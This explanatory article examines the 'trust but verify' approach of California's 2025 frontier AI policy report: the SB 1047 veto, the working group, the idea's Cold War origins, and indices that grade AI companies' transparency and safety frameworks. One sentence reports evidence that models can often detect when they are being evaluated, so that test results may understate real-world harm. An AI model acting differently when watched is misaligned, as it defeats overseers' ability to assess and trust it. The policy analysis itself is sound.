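# "Trust but verify" in the 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy

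## What was the California working group asked to do, and what did it publish?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, is a report on how California might govern the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for it in September 2024, on the day he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm from such models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the work. The group released a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June 2025. The report's eight principles rest on an ethos the group called "trust but verify", which means that lawmakers should draw on what AI companies know about their own systems and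 have others check the companies' claims.

### Foundation models and frontier models

A foundation model is an AI model on which people can build many different applications. The same model can write computer code, hold a conversation in several languages and work through a science problem. Making one takes large amounts of data and computing power. European Union law calls these systems general-purpose AI models.

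Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Bommasani and colleagues' examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The list changes constantly, because a model no longer counts as a frontier model once better ones overtake it.

This is awkward for lawmakers, who have to say in advance which models a rule covers. Most have used a numerical threshold, usually based on training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations and applied only where that computing power cost more than $100 million.

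### The veto of SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, wrote SB 1047. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press's legislative tracker entry, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even basic functions whenever a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

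Wiener found this incoherent, complaining in a California State Senate press release that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both objections arise because a model's size is a poor guide to the danger it poses, but they point to different remedies. Testing what models can do would address the worry about small but dangerous models, while rules on how people use models would address the worry about basic functions.

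Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and wrote that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not act. But he said any solution must be informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define that phrase, but on a plain reading it means an evidence-based study of what the models can do now and where their abilities are heading. Wiener answered that leading AI researchers had helped craft the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. He added that without the bill, the public would depend on unenforceable voluntary commitments.

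### The mandate and the people

The request for a report went out the same day. According to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were to help the state develop "workable guardrails" for deploying generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. The announcement repeated the language of the veto in describing the work, which would center on a science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks.

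Li, a computer scientist, created the AI project ImageNet and co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Cuéllar is president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Chayes is dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. Their group was called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers, with five senior advisors and a writing and editing group of thirteen.

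One of the three, Li, had already publicly opposed SB 1047. In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, published in *Fortune* on 6 August 2024, Li (2024) argued that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for misuse that no developer could fully predict. She also argued that its shutdown requirement would deter people from building on openly available models, which would hurt university research. (The bill as passed limited the shutdown duty to models and copies under the developer's control.) She called the cost and computing threshold arbitrary, a complaint that anticipated the veto. She added that she was not against AI governance and offered to work with Wiener on better legislation. When Newsom named her to lead the group, Fortune (2024) described her as a vocal opponent of the bill and noted that her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230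 million.

Cuéllar and Chayes took no position on the bill in the statements they gave for the governor's announcement. They and Li are not among the 228 signatories of *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*. Two people who later worked on the report did sign: Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley, who became a senior advisor, and his colleague Ion Stoica, who reviewed the draft.

Supporters of the bill also took part in the review. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio had replied to Li in the same magazine nine days after her article. *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024) stated his disagreement with her. He had also joined the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in a letter to state leaders. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton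 and colleagues, 2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Bengio and Lessig were both among the 24 reviewers of the draft report. Anyone who suspected the group of leaning toward the governor's view could point to Li's article. The list of reviewers partly answers that suspicion, although reviewers can comment on a text but do not control it.

### From draft to final version

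In December 2024, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models explained its plan in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). The group said it would review the scientific literature on frontier models, release a first draft early in 2025, take outside comments, and publish a final report by summer for the governor and the Legislature to consider.

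The draft appeared on 18 March 2025, and the California Governor's Office's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) invited comments on it. CalMatters (2025) covered the reaction and reported that about 30 AI bills were before the Legislature at the time. Wiener praised the draft and said that his office was considering which recommendations to put into SB 53, his narrower successor to the vetoed bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association liked the care the group had taken to survey existing law so that new rules would not duplicate it. Jonathan Mehta Stein, of the advocacy group California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, thought that the draft mainly recommended a wait-and-see approach, and he wanted recommendations that lawmakers could act on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, also wanted more specific proposals but called the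 draft progress.

The group received over 60 submissions by the 8 April deadline, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Some covered specialized topics, such as liability and insurance in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025). Like Stein, other respondents asked for more detail. Several pointed out that the draft recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents without precisely defining an incident. Others doubted that the state had the technical expertise to regulate AI at all.

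Bommasani and colleagues kept the draft's structure but revised every main section. They added a discussion of the First Amendment, which companies might use to challenge mandatory disclosure, and clarified that their proposed legal protection for good-faith testing was meant for outside researchers, not AI companies. They also strengthened their warning against rules based only on training compute.

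The most substantial addition was new evidence of risk, which had strengthened the case for concern in the three months between the two versions. Much of it came from AI companies. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both companies reported this in system cards, the documents that developers publish about their own models.

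The California Governor's Office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) presented the final version of the report as a response to a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The working group made a milder case for state action, arguing that states could try out new policies while working toward common rules, so that developers would not face a patchwork of requirements.

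### An advisory document with eight principles

The report has no legal force and does not argue for or against any piece of legislation. It is scholarly work by its contributors, who did not speak for their institutions. Although the governor's announcement spoke of generative AI in general, the group concentrated on frontier models and left aside the effects of AI on jobs, the environmental cost of data centers and many specific kinds of misuse.

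Five of the eight principles cover how to make policy and whom it should apply to. Under these, policymakers should balance AI's benefits against its material risks (1); use a broad range of evidence, including modeling and historical cases as well as observed harms (2); take early design choices seriously, because they are hard to reverse (3); collect reports of harm after a model's release (7); and fit any threshold to the purpose of the rule (8). The other three express "trust but verify". Under these, policymakers should align companies' incentives so that policy can use their expertise while others independently verify their safety claims (4). They should also require greater transparency, since the public and the government lack basic information (5), and obtain it through whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public disclosure (6).

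The group meant the eight as a package, so a law that took up only one or two of them would follow its advice only in part. The report was soon used in legislation, and how fully that legislation follows the advice is an open question. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described Wiener's new bill as an attempt to implement the recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and the announcement from the California Governor's Office (2025) included a joint statement by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes.

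Principle 8 addresses the complaint about size that Newsom made in his veto message. Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and there are fairly well-established methods for measuring it. But it is a weak predictor of risk because it doesn't account for how widely people use a model or for what. The working group concluded that compute, if lawmakers use it at all, works best as an easy first filter to identify developers who may deserve a closer look. The group also advised against relying on generic measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models.

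### A trajectory that experts could not agree on

Newsom had asked for a trajectory analysis, but the group could not give him a single answer. It relied mainly on the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* for its account of capabilities and risks. Bengio led that report, and 96 experts contributed to it. They disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming years, and there was partial evidence for each view.

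The evidence was stronger for harms that had already happened, such as scams, fake intimate images, biased outputs and breaches of privacy. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control over AI systems was growing but unclear. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought they could cause society-wide harm within months.

The international report called the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for proof, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to reduce the risk.

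Commissioning more research alone would not settle the matter, because the companies hold much of the relevant evidence. Bommasani and colleagues observed, in a passage the Assembly committee later quoted, that the frontier laboratories have the fullest information about what their models can do and what risks those models pose. Legislators, outside scientists and the public see mostly what the developers choose to publish. The group therefore had to work out what a state can usefully do when experts disagree about the danger and the companies it might regulate have most of the information.

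## What does "trust but verify" mean in the report?

Bommasani and colleagues explained "trust but verify" most fully at the start of their section on transparency, where they described two steps. Lawmakers first recognize that developers have "distinctive insights and expertise" about their own technology, then make sure that people outside a company can validate its claims. The group said little more about what it meant by "trust", and the word can have several meanings that would lead to quite different laws.

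### Where the phrase appears

The exact phrase appears only four times. In the executive summary, the group applied it to all eight principles and added only that the approach considers innovation while reducing material risks. Someone who read only the summary could take the phrase as a general call for balance.

The phrase has a narrower role in Principle 5, where greater transparency is one part of "a trust-but-verify approach" and public trust is one of the expected benefits. In the report, "trust" therefore means both the confidence policymakers initially place in developers and the confidence the public may gain after verification.

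Principle 4 expresses the idea without using the phrase, recommending that policy build on industry expertise while setting up ways to "independently verify safety claims and risk assessments". The report twice gives a close variant, "Trust expertise, but verify claims through third-party evaluation", as the lesson of the energy industry. Energy companies' own researchers forecast global warming while the companies told the public that the science was uncertain. This variant is the most helpful wording in the report because it specifies both what to trust and what to verify. The companies' climate modelers were good at their work, so their expertise deserved trust, but the companies' public statements did not.

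The report last uses the phrase when it describes how the group revised its draft. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that several changes had strengthened the foundation for a "trust but verify" approach. In two of those changes, they widened the approach by arguing that policy should also consider models a developer uses internally, whether or not it releases them, and should align the incentives of auditors and regulators as well as those of developers. The second change implies that auditors and regulators may have interests of their own.

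The phrase was already in the March draft. SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations to consider* (2025), published the day after the draft, described a two-pronged transparency strategy built around "trust but verify". The draft also contained much of the reasoning. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing three weeks before the final version, quoted the draft's case for "third-party verification mechanisms", and the group kept that wording.

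### What lawmakers would be trusting

Trusting developers could mean believing that they know the most about their models, letting them choose their own safety methods, or presuming that they act in good faith. A legislator who believed only that developers know the most would want a law that gets that information out of the companies. One who trusted developers to choose their own methods might require each to have a safety plan but leave its contents to the company. One who presumed good faith might be content with voluntary promises.

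The belief about knowledge has by far the clearest support in the report. It is what the group meant by "distinctive insights and expertise", and why the energy lesson begins with "trust expertise". Developers' knowledge is a reason to ask them first, but Bommasani and colleagues wrote that developers alone are "simply inadequate" to understand the technology fully, especially its risks and harms, because it is new, complex and spreading fast.

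Support for letting developers choose their methods is weaker. The group thought that safety frameworks, in which developers say how they assess catastrophic risks and what they will do at set thresholds, "may offer a pathway for industry consensus". It also wanted incentives for developers to "create and follow through on stated safety practices", which assumes that developers write those practices. Other passages point toward firmer public control. Under Principle 4, policymakers develop the standards for what companies must publish. The group also wrote approvingly of California's building codes, which limit the height of a stair to 7.5 inches. It called the codes "extremely prescriptive" but noted that homes still get built every day. A state that followed this example could value developers' expertise and still tell them which tests to run.

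The group did not presume that AI companies were acting in good faith. It introduced its tobacco and oil cases by saying it did not mean to suggest that AI companies had the same motives as the companies in those cases. It then noted that many AI companies had published safety frameworks, but that "only time will bear out" whether real accountability would match the declarations. That sentence was already in the draft, as a quotation in Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* shows. Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies were more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies had been, citing AI companies' safety reports and openly released models. The group recorded the objection but kept the sentence about accountability.

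The group could justify checks without accusing anyone. It observed that companies have to earn a return on investment and that policy can help keep them aligned with public goals. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil liberties nonprofit, similarly commented on the draft that a company may sincerely commit to openness and then become less willing to honor the commitment as its business incentives change.

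### What outsiders would be verifying, and whether they could

Principle 4 refers to safety claims and risk assessments. A developer might claim, for example, that its model gives novices no meaningful help in making a biological weapon, and describe the tests behind that claim. Outside experts can repeat at least some of those tests if they have access to the model and enough detail about the method. CDT warned that a summary rating such as "low" or "medium" risk would not be enough to let them do so.

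It is harder to check whether a developer keeps its published commitments, because the evidence is inside the company. A researcher who tests a released model may find flaws in it, but she cannot tell whether the company ran the tests it had promised or ignored their results, while an employee often can. Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. This may not break any existing law, so they suggested that whistleblower protections could cover more than reports of lawbreaking.

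Verification also extends to whether a law applies to a company at all. The group cited earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may have little effect if each company decides for itself whether it is covered. It therefore advised lawmakers to consider whether outsiders can measure the quantity a threshold is based on. Outsiders may be able to reproduce the results of a risk evaluation. To confirm how much compute a developer used for training, they may have to monitor its use of computing resources, and they may have no way to observe the size of its training data.

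The group leaned toward having people outside both industry and government do the checking. It argued that policy should often favor public disclosure, because government resources are limited and citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm from a technology. The group also counted on thousands of outside researchers willing to test models for risks. Government has a smaller role. An agency or a certified auditor could receive information too sensitive to publish, and states could draw on federal AI institutions to run standardized evaluations.

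The report is firmer about disclosure than about verification. Principle 4 begins with "requirements on industry to publish information", but in its two-step account the report says only that outsiders should be *able* to validate claims. The main tools for verification are protections for whistleblowers and third-party researchers. These remove legal obstacles, but they do not require researchers to test anything or developers to give anyone access.

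CDT noted that the draft recommended protections for independent researchers but left out third-party risk assessments before a model's release. It urged the group to consider how to encourage developers to give qualified evaluators early access. In the final version, the group wanted developers to be clear about how much time and access any outside testers had before release, but it did not recommend requiring developers to grant that access. Principle 8 does list third-party assessment, along with disclosure and incident reporting, among the measures for which lawmakers might set a threshold, so a legislature could require assessments and remain within the group's advice.

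### From a Soviet slogan to an arms treaty

"Trust, but verify" is a rhyming Russian saying, *doveryai, no proveryai*. It is probably not very old, as nothing like it appears in Vladimir Dal's large nineteenth-century collection of Russian proverbs. It became a set phrase in 1938, late in Stalin's Great Purge, when *Pravda* and other newspapers used versions of it to describe how the Communist Party should manage its officials. Superiors were to avoid "blind distrust" of the people under them but keep checking their work.

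Americans know the phrase through Ronald Reagan. Suzanne Massie, a writer on Russian culture who met him many times between 1984 and 1987, told him that Russians like to talk in proverbs and taught him this one. Reagan used it so often that at the signing of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev complained that he repeated it at every meeting.

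The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each government gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers, with their locations. Inspectors from each side then visited the other's bases to check the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could return at short notice for years afterward. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. Reagan's "verify" therefore meant that each side disclosed its missiles and had the right to inspect the other's sites.

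Bommasani and colleagues did not mention Reagan or the treaty, but the comparison shows how much the phrase leaves unsettled.

| | INF Treaty, 1987 | California report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares? | Both governments, to each other | Developers, mainly to the public |
| Who inspects? | Officials of the other government, on site | Mainly outside researchers and the public, with some role for auditors and agencies |
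| Is the duty mutual? | Yes | No |
| What follows a breach? | Diplomatic protest and, in the end, withdrawal | Public scrutiny and perhaps lawsuits; any penalty depends on later legislation |

The treaty's inspectors had two advantages over outside AI researchers. They could count missiles using definitions both sides had agreed on, whereas Bommasani and colleagues described current methods for evaluating AI models as "nascent and ad hoc". The inspectors also had a right of entry, while an outside AI researcher may have to use the same version of a model as any customer, under terms of service that can forbid the research.

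Each superpower also had a reason to accept the other's inspections, because it could inspect the other in return. A developer gets nothing equivalent from the state, so the group offered other incentives, such as less exposure to lawsuits if the developer can show that it follows good practice.

California is better able to respond to cheating than either superpower was, because neither could fine the other. When the United States concluded that Russia had built a banned missile, which Russia denied, its last resort was to leave the treaty, which it did in 2019. A state legislature can penalize false statements and compel companies to hand over documents. In this respect, the relationship between a government and a developer is closer to the one *Pravda* was writing about in 1938, in which one party has authority over the other and does all the checking.

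### Why check someone you trust?

An obvious complaint about the phrase is that anyone who really trusts a person doesn't need to check on them. Two American secretaries of state have in effect agreed and replaced the word "trust". John Kerry, announcing a plan with Russia in 2013 to dispose of Syria's chemical weapons, said Reagan's adage needed an update and proposed "verify and verify". In 2020, Mike Pompeo recommended "distrust and verify" in dealing with China.

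The complaint is a good one if trust means presuming good faith, but it is much weaker if trust means relying on expertise, because honest experts make mistakes. CDT argued that outsiders cannot assume a developer's internal assessments are rigorous "even if the developer performed those assessments in good faith". The science of AI assessment is young, and tests often go wrong because someone ran them badly or based them on a false assumption.

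One of CDT's examples concerned FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had reported a score of 32% for its o3-mini model. When the research group Epoch AI ran its own test, the model scored 11%, as Transformer reported in March 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power during the test, or a different selection of problems. None of these explanations involves a lie, but without Epoch's test, anyone who relied on OpenAI's score could have badly misjudged how well the model would perform when others used it.

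Trusting people can also mean giving them a job, which is an older sense of the word. Mikhail Tomsky, a Soviet trade union leader, used it this way in 1926 when he spoke to a union congress about embezzlement. He told the delegates that he trusts a person when he elects him and checks up on him afterward. Much of public life works this way. Few treasurers, for example, are insulted by an annual audit.

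The complaint is hardest to answer when no outsider can test a claim. If only the developer knows how much data went into a model, a government has to gain access to the company, find an employee who will talk, or trust the developer without verifying the claim.

### A firmer version in 2026

Scott Singer, one of the report's two lead writers, later led a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the principle into practice. Cuéllar contributed, but by the time the study was published he had moved to Anthropic, one of the developers whose claims others are supposed to check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traced the approach to the California report and used it to explain Wiener's law, SB 53.

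They specified more clearly than the working group had who is responsible for each half of the phrase. Companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design and carry out "appropriate risk management practices" and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies verify the companies' claims about risks and about how well those practices work.

Trust now includes letting developers choose their methods, which the 2025 group had only hinted at. This goes further than accepting that developers know the most, because a company may know which test would be the most revealing and still prefer one that is cheaper or easier to pass. The argument for leaving the choice to companies is that the technology changes too quickly for a government to write detailed rules that stay useful. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also warned that premature action could entrench ineffective policies. But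 a developer can follow its own plan faithfully and still cause harm if the plan is poor, so verification has to cover whether the plan works as well as whether the developer is honest.

The 2026 paper gave government bodies the central part in that work, whereas the 2025 report relied more on outside researchers and the public. This is partly because the 2025 report surveyed options for a legislature, while the 2026 paper explained a statute. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still wanted a "robust verification ecosystem", which could include outside evaluators. But an agency can have legal powers to demand information, which independent researchers lack. It also needs people who can understand what companies send, and some commenters on the 2025 draft doubted that California had them.

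## Why rely on developers' own safety work, and why not rely on it alone?

A government that wants to know whether a frontier model is dangerous has to start with the company that built it. Bommasani and colleagues accepted this for practical reasons, but they did not think companies should be the only judges of the risks of products they sell. Both parts of the argument depend on how AI companies behave, and several groups of researchers have since graded the companies on what they disclose and promise.

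### What developers know and already produce

A developer chooses its model's training data, can test versions that it never releases, and may use the model internally long before the public can. The working group itself relied on what developers learn this way. Besides OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons, the final version of its report quoted Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google wrote that the model had set off an early warning for cyberattacks, and that a revision in the next few months might be able to cut the cost of a major attack by a factor of ten or more. Outsiders could test the released model, but they knew far less about later versions.

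Disclosure can also require little work or sacrifice. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that companies already produce much of the relevant information for internal use. They added that the AI industry is not at the "Pareto frontier", the point at which getting more of one good thing means giving up some of another. A company can describe a general risk that other models have already shown without helping an attacker, and it can publish what its competitors already know without giving away a trade secret. In their view, companies will face hard trade-offs between openness and other values only after they have made these easy disclosures.

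The safety frameworks that many developers had published also gave lawmakers something to start from, written by people who work with the models.

The state had little to put in place of developers' own safety work. California's building codes can specify the height of a stair because, as the group noted, they reached their present balance through a great deal of trial and error. AI testing has had no comparable history. A test for help with biological weapons has to measure how much a model adds to a person's abilities, and there was no common standard for doing so. There was also new evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so a good result might understate the harm a model could do in real use. If the legislature had written the tests of 2025 into law, it might have committed the state to measuring the wrong thing.

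This last reason supports only limited reliance on developers. If the tests are too immature for a government to mandate, no one should accept a developer's results from them without question.

### Private knowledge and commercial incentives

Economists call it an information asymmetry when one side of a relationship knows much more than the other. This is often harmless, as when a patient relies on a doctor, but it becomes a problem when the better-informed side gains from keeping quiet. If a company says its product is safe, outsiders cannot tell from that statement alone whether it looked for dangers and found none, or found some and hid them.

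Bommasani and colleagues used the history of tobacco to show that companies may publicly cast doubt on harms their own research has confirmed. By the 1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society reported that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. The companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they stressed uncertainty and funded organizations that would call for more studies. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first federal warning label, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous", after the companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal documents, and a 1998 settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

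In the energy case, 63–83% of the warming projections by ExxonMobil's researchers proved accurate, according to a 2023 study by Geoffrey Supran and colleagues, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published a booklet that played down the risk to the climate, six months after an engineer had warned the institute's own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

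The group concluded that third-party assessment could have led to better policy in the energy case. That is plausible but hard to establish, because independent scientists had already published much the same conclusions as the companies' researchers had reached. Policymakers had this outside evidence but did not know that the companies privately agreed with it. That knowledge would have made the public doubts much harder to sustain. The two histories therefore make a stronger case for disclosing internal research than for commissioning more outside research.

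Outside researchers can't study an unreleased frontier AI model unless its developer cooperates, which strengthens the argument both for relying on developers' own safety work and for not relying on it alone. By contrast, doctors could count deaths among smokers and climate scientists could measure carbon dioxide without a company's permission.

### The objection that AI companies are more forthcoming

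The commenters who thought AI companies more cooperative than tobacco companies also said that AI companies help develop documentation standards and invite outsiders to test their systems by attacking them. This objection has some force. The working group took some of its most worrying evidence from the AI companies' own publications, whereas a tobacco company of the 1950s would not have announced that its next cigarette might be more dangerous than the last.

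The group had said it was not suggesting that the motives were the same, and its argument does not depend on their being so. Careful and honest people also have investors to satisfy. Their company may publish good results promptly and bad ones more slowly, or decide that a doubtful result needs more study, without anyone intending to deceive. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that competitive pressure might discourage companies from joining safety frameworks or being open about evidence.

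Whether AI companies are in fact more open than the objection's opponents fear is something researchers can measure, at least in part.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since October 2023. They score each company on 100 questions about its most important model, giving a point for each one on which the company discloses enough information. "Upstream" questions cover what went into the model, such as data, labor and computing power, "model" questions cover its abilities, risks and safeguards, and "downstream" questions cover how people use it and what effects it has.

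For the third edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies to prepare their own reports and searched public documents for information on six important companies that did not. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could contest their scores, and on average they gained almost ten points by correcting or adding to what they had disclosed.

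The index scores companies on how open they are, not on whether their models are safe. It is also not fully independent of the California report, because three of the eight people who wrote the index's 2025 edition, including Bommasani, had worked on the report.

The California group used the 2024 edition, in which 14 developers averaged 58 points out of 100, up from 37 for ten developers the year before. Much of the improvement came from companies publishing information for the first time at the researchers' request. But averages remained low in areas that matter for safety policy: 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigations (a developer's measures to reduce a model's risks) and 15% for downstream impact. The group cited these figures as evidence that the most influential developers were "extremely opaque on critical topics".

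### What changed in the 2025 edition

The average for the 13 companies in the 2025 edition fell to 40.69. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six points or fewer.

Wan and colleagues had rewritten most of the test, so these falls do not simply measure growing secrecy. Nine questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 adapted old ones, often with a stricter standard. In earlier years, for instance, a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in very broad terms, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The set of companies had also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney received scores for the first time, all below the average.

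The areas the California group had highlighted did not all move in the same direction. The table pairs each area with its nearest equivalent in 2025.

| Area | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (2025: size, contents and access) | 34% | 15% |
| How developers obtain data | 32% | 31% |
| Risks | 47% | 32% |
| Risk mitigations | 31% | 37% |
| Downstream impact | 15% | 29% |

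Some evidence of decline does not depend on the new questions. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024, but the researchers had to compile them in 2025. Companies gave various reasons for declining, and one said its team was too busy.

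The results on testing are the most useful for verifying safety claims. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published enough code and detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Three companies reported how well their safeguards worked, but none in a way that others could reproduce. Wan and colleagues attributed the difference between ability and risk testing to incentives. A good score on an ability test helps sell a model, whereas a published risk can become evidence in a lawsuit. This is a mild version of the pattern in the tobacco and energy cases, and it can arise without bad faith.

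No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and earned every upstream point. This is good evidence that a company can be open about its data and computing power and stay in business, but weaker evidence that frontier developers can. IBM told the researchers that one of its Granite 3 models had cost about $10 million in total, a tenth of the $100 million in computing costs at which SB 1047 would have begun to apply. IBM also sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies were consistently the most open. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggested that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little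 to gain from a very high one. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Lawmakers would be relying on developers' safety frameworks as well as their openness, so it matters what developers promise in them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and supported each of their 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

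Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and her co-authors also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The gap was largest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that combined the best existing practices there would score 75%, against a median of 20%.

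The low scores partly reflect the standard used. Nuclear and aviation companies have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low scores might be natural in such a young field. Their criteria came from a framework that SaferAI's own researchers helped write, and a different team might have weighted them differently. The scores are also based on what companies had written down, and their actual practices may be better or worse.

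The detailed findings are harder to explain away because they concern how the promises are worded. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision. Several measured risk by comparison with competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

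Such wording causes a problem for "trust but verify" that better access to models would not solve. An outsider can check a promise only if it is clear what would break it. If a company says that it may consider a pause and then does not pause, it has not broken its promise. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were more useful for helping companies develop their own methods than for letting outsiders hold them to account. There is a practical case for vague wording, since no one knows exactly what the next generation of models will do, but it leaves a regulator with little to enforce. That matters more now that laws in California and the European Union use these frameworks.

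### Whether companies kept their earlier promises

Companies made an earlier set of promises to the Biden administration, including one to protect model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training, which a thief could use to copy it. Wan and colleagues cited a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, who looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept these promises. They found the least evidence for the promise on weight security, and 11 of the companies had published nothing relevant by the end of 2024.

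A company that stayed silent about its security may still have kept its promise, since it may have had excellent security and kept the details private. But in the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures against theft, some for the first time because of the index. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Concern about helping thieves therefore evidently does not fully explain the earlier silence.

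The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives more recent grades. A panel of outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is worth 4. It also cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

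The grades come from an organization with a point of view. The Future of Life Institute aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it publishes the index partly to pressure companies through their reputations. The reviewers also depend on what companies choose to disclose. Fortune (2025) reported that for the previous edition they used public material and survey answers from only five of the eight companies. A company that does good work in private may therefore get a worse grade than it deserves.

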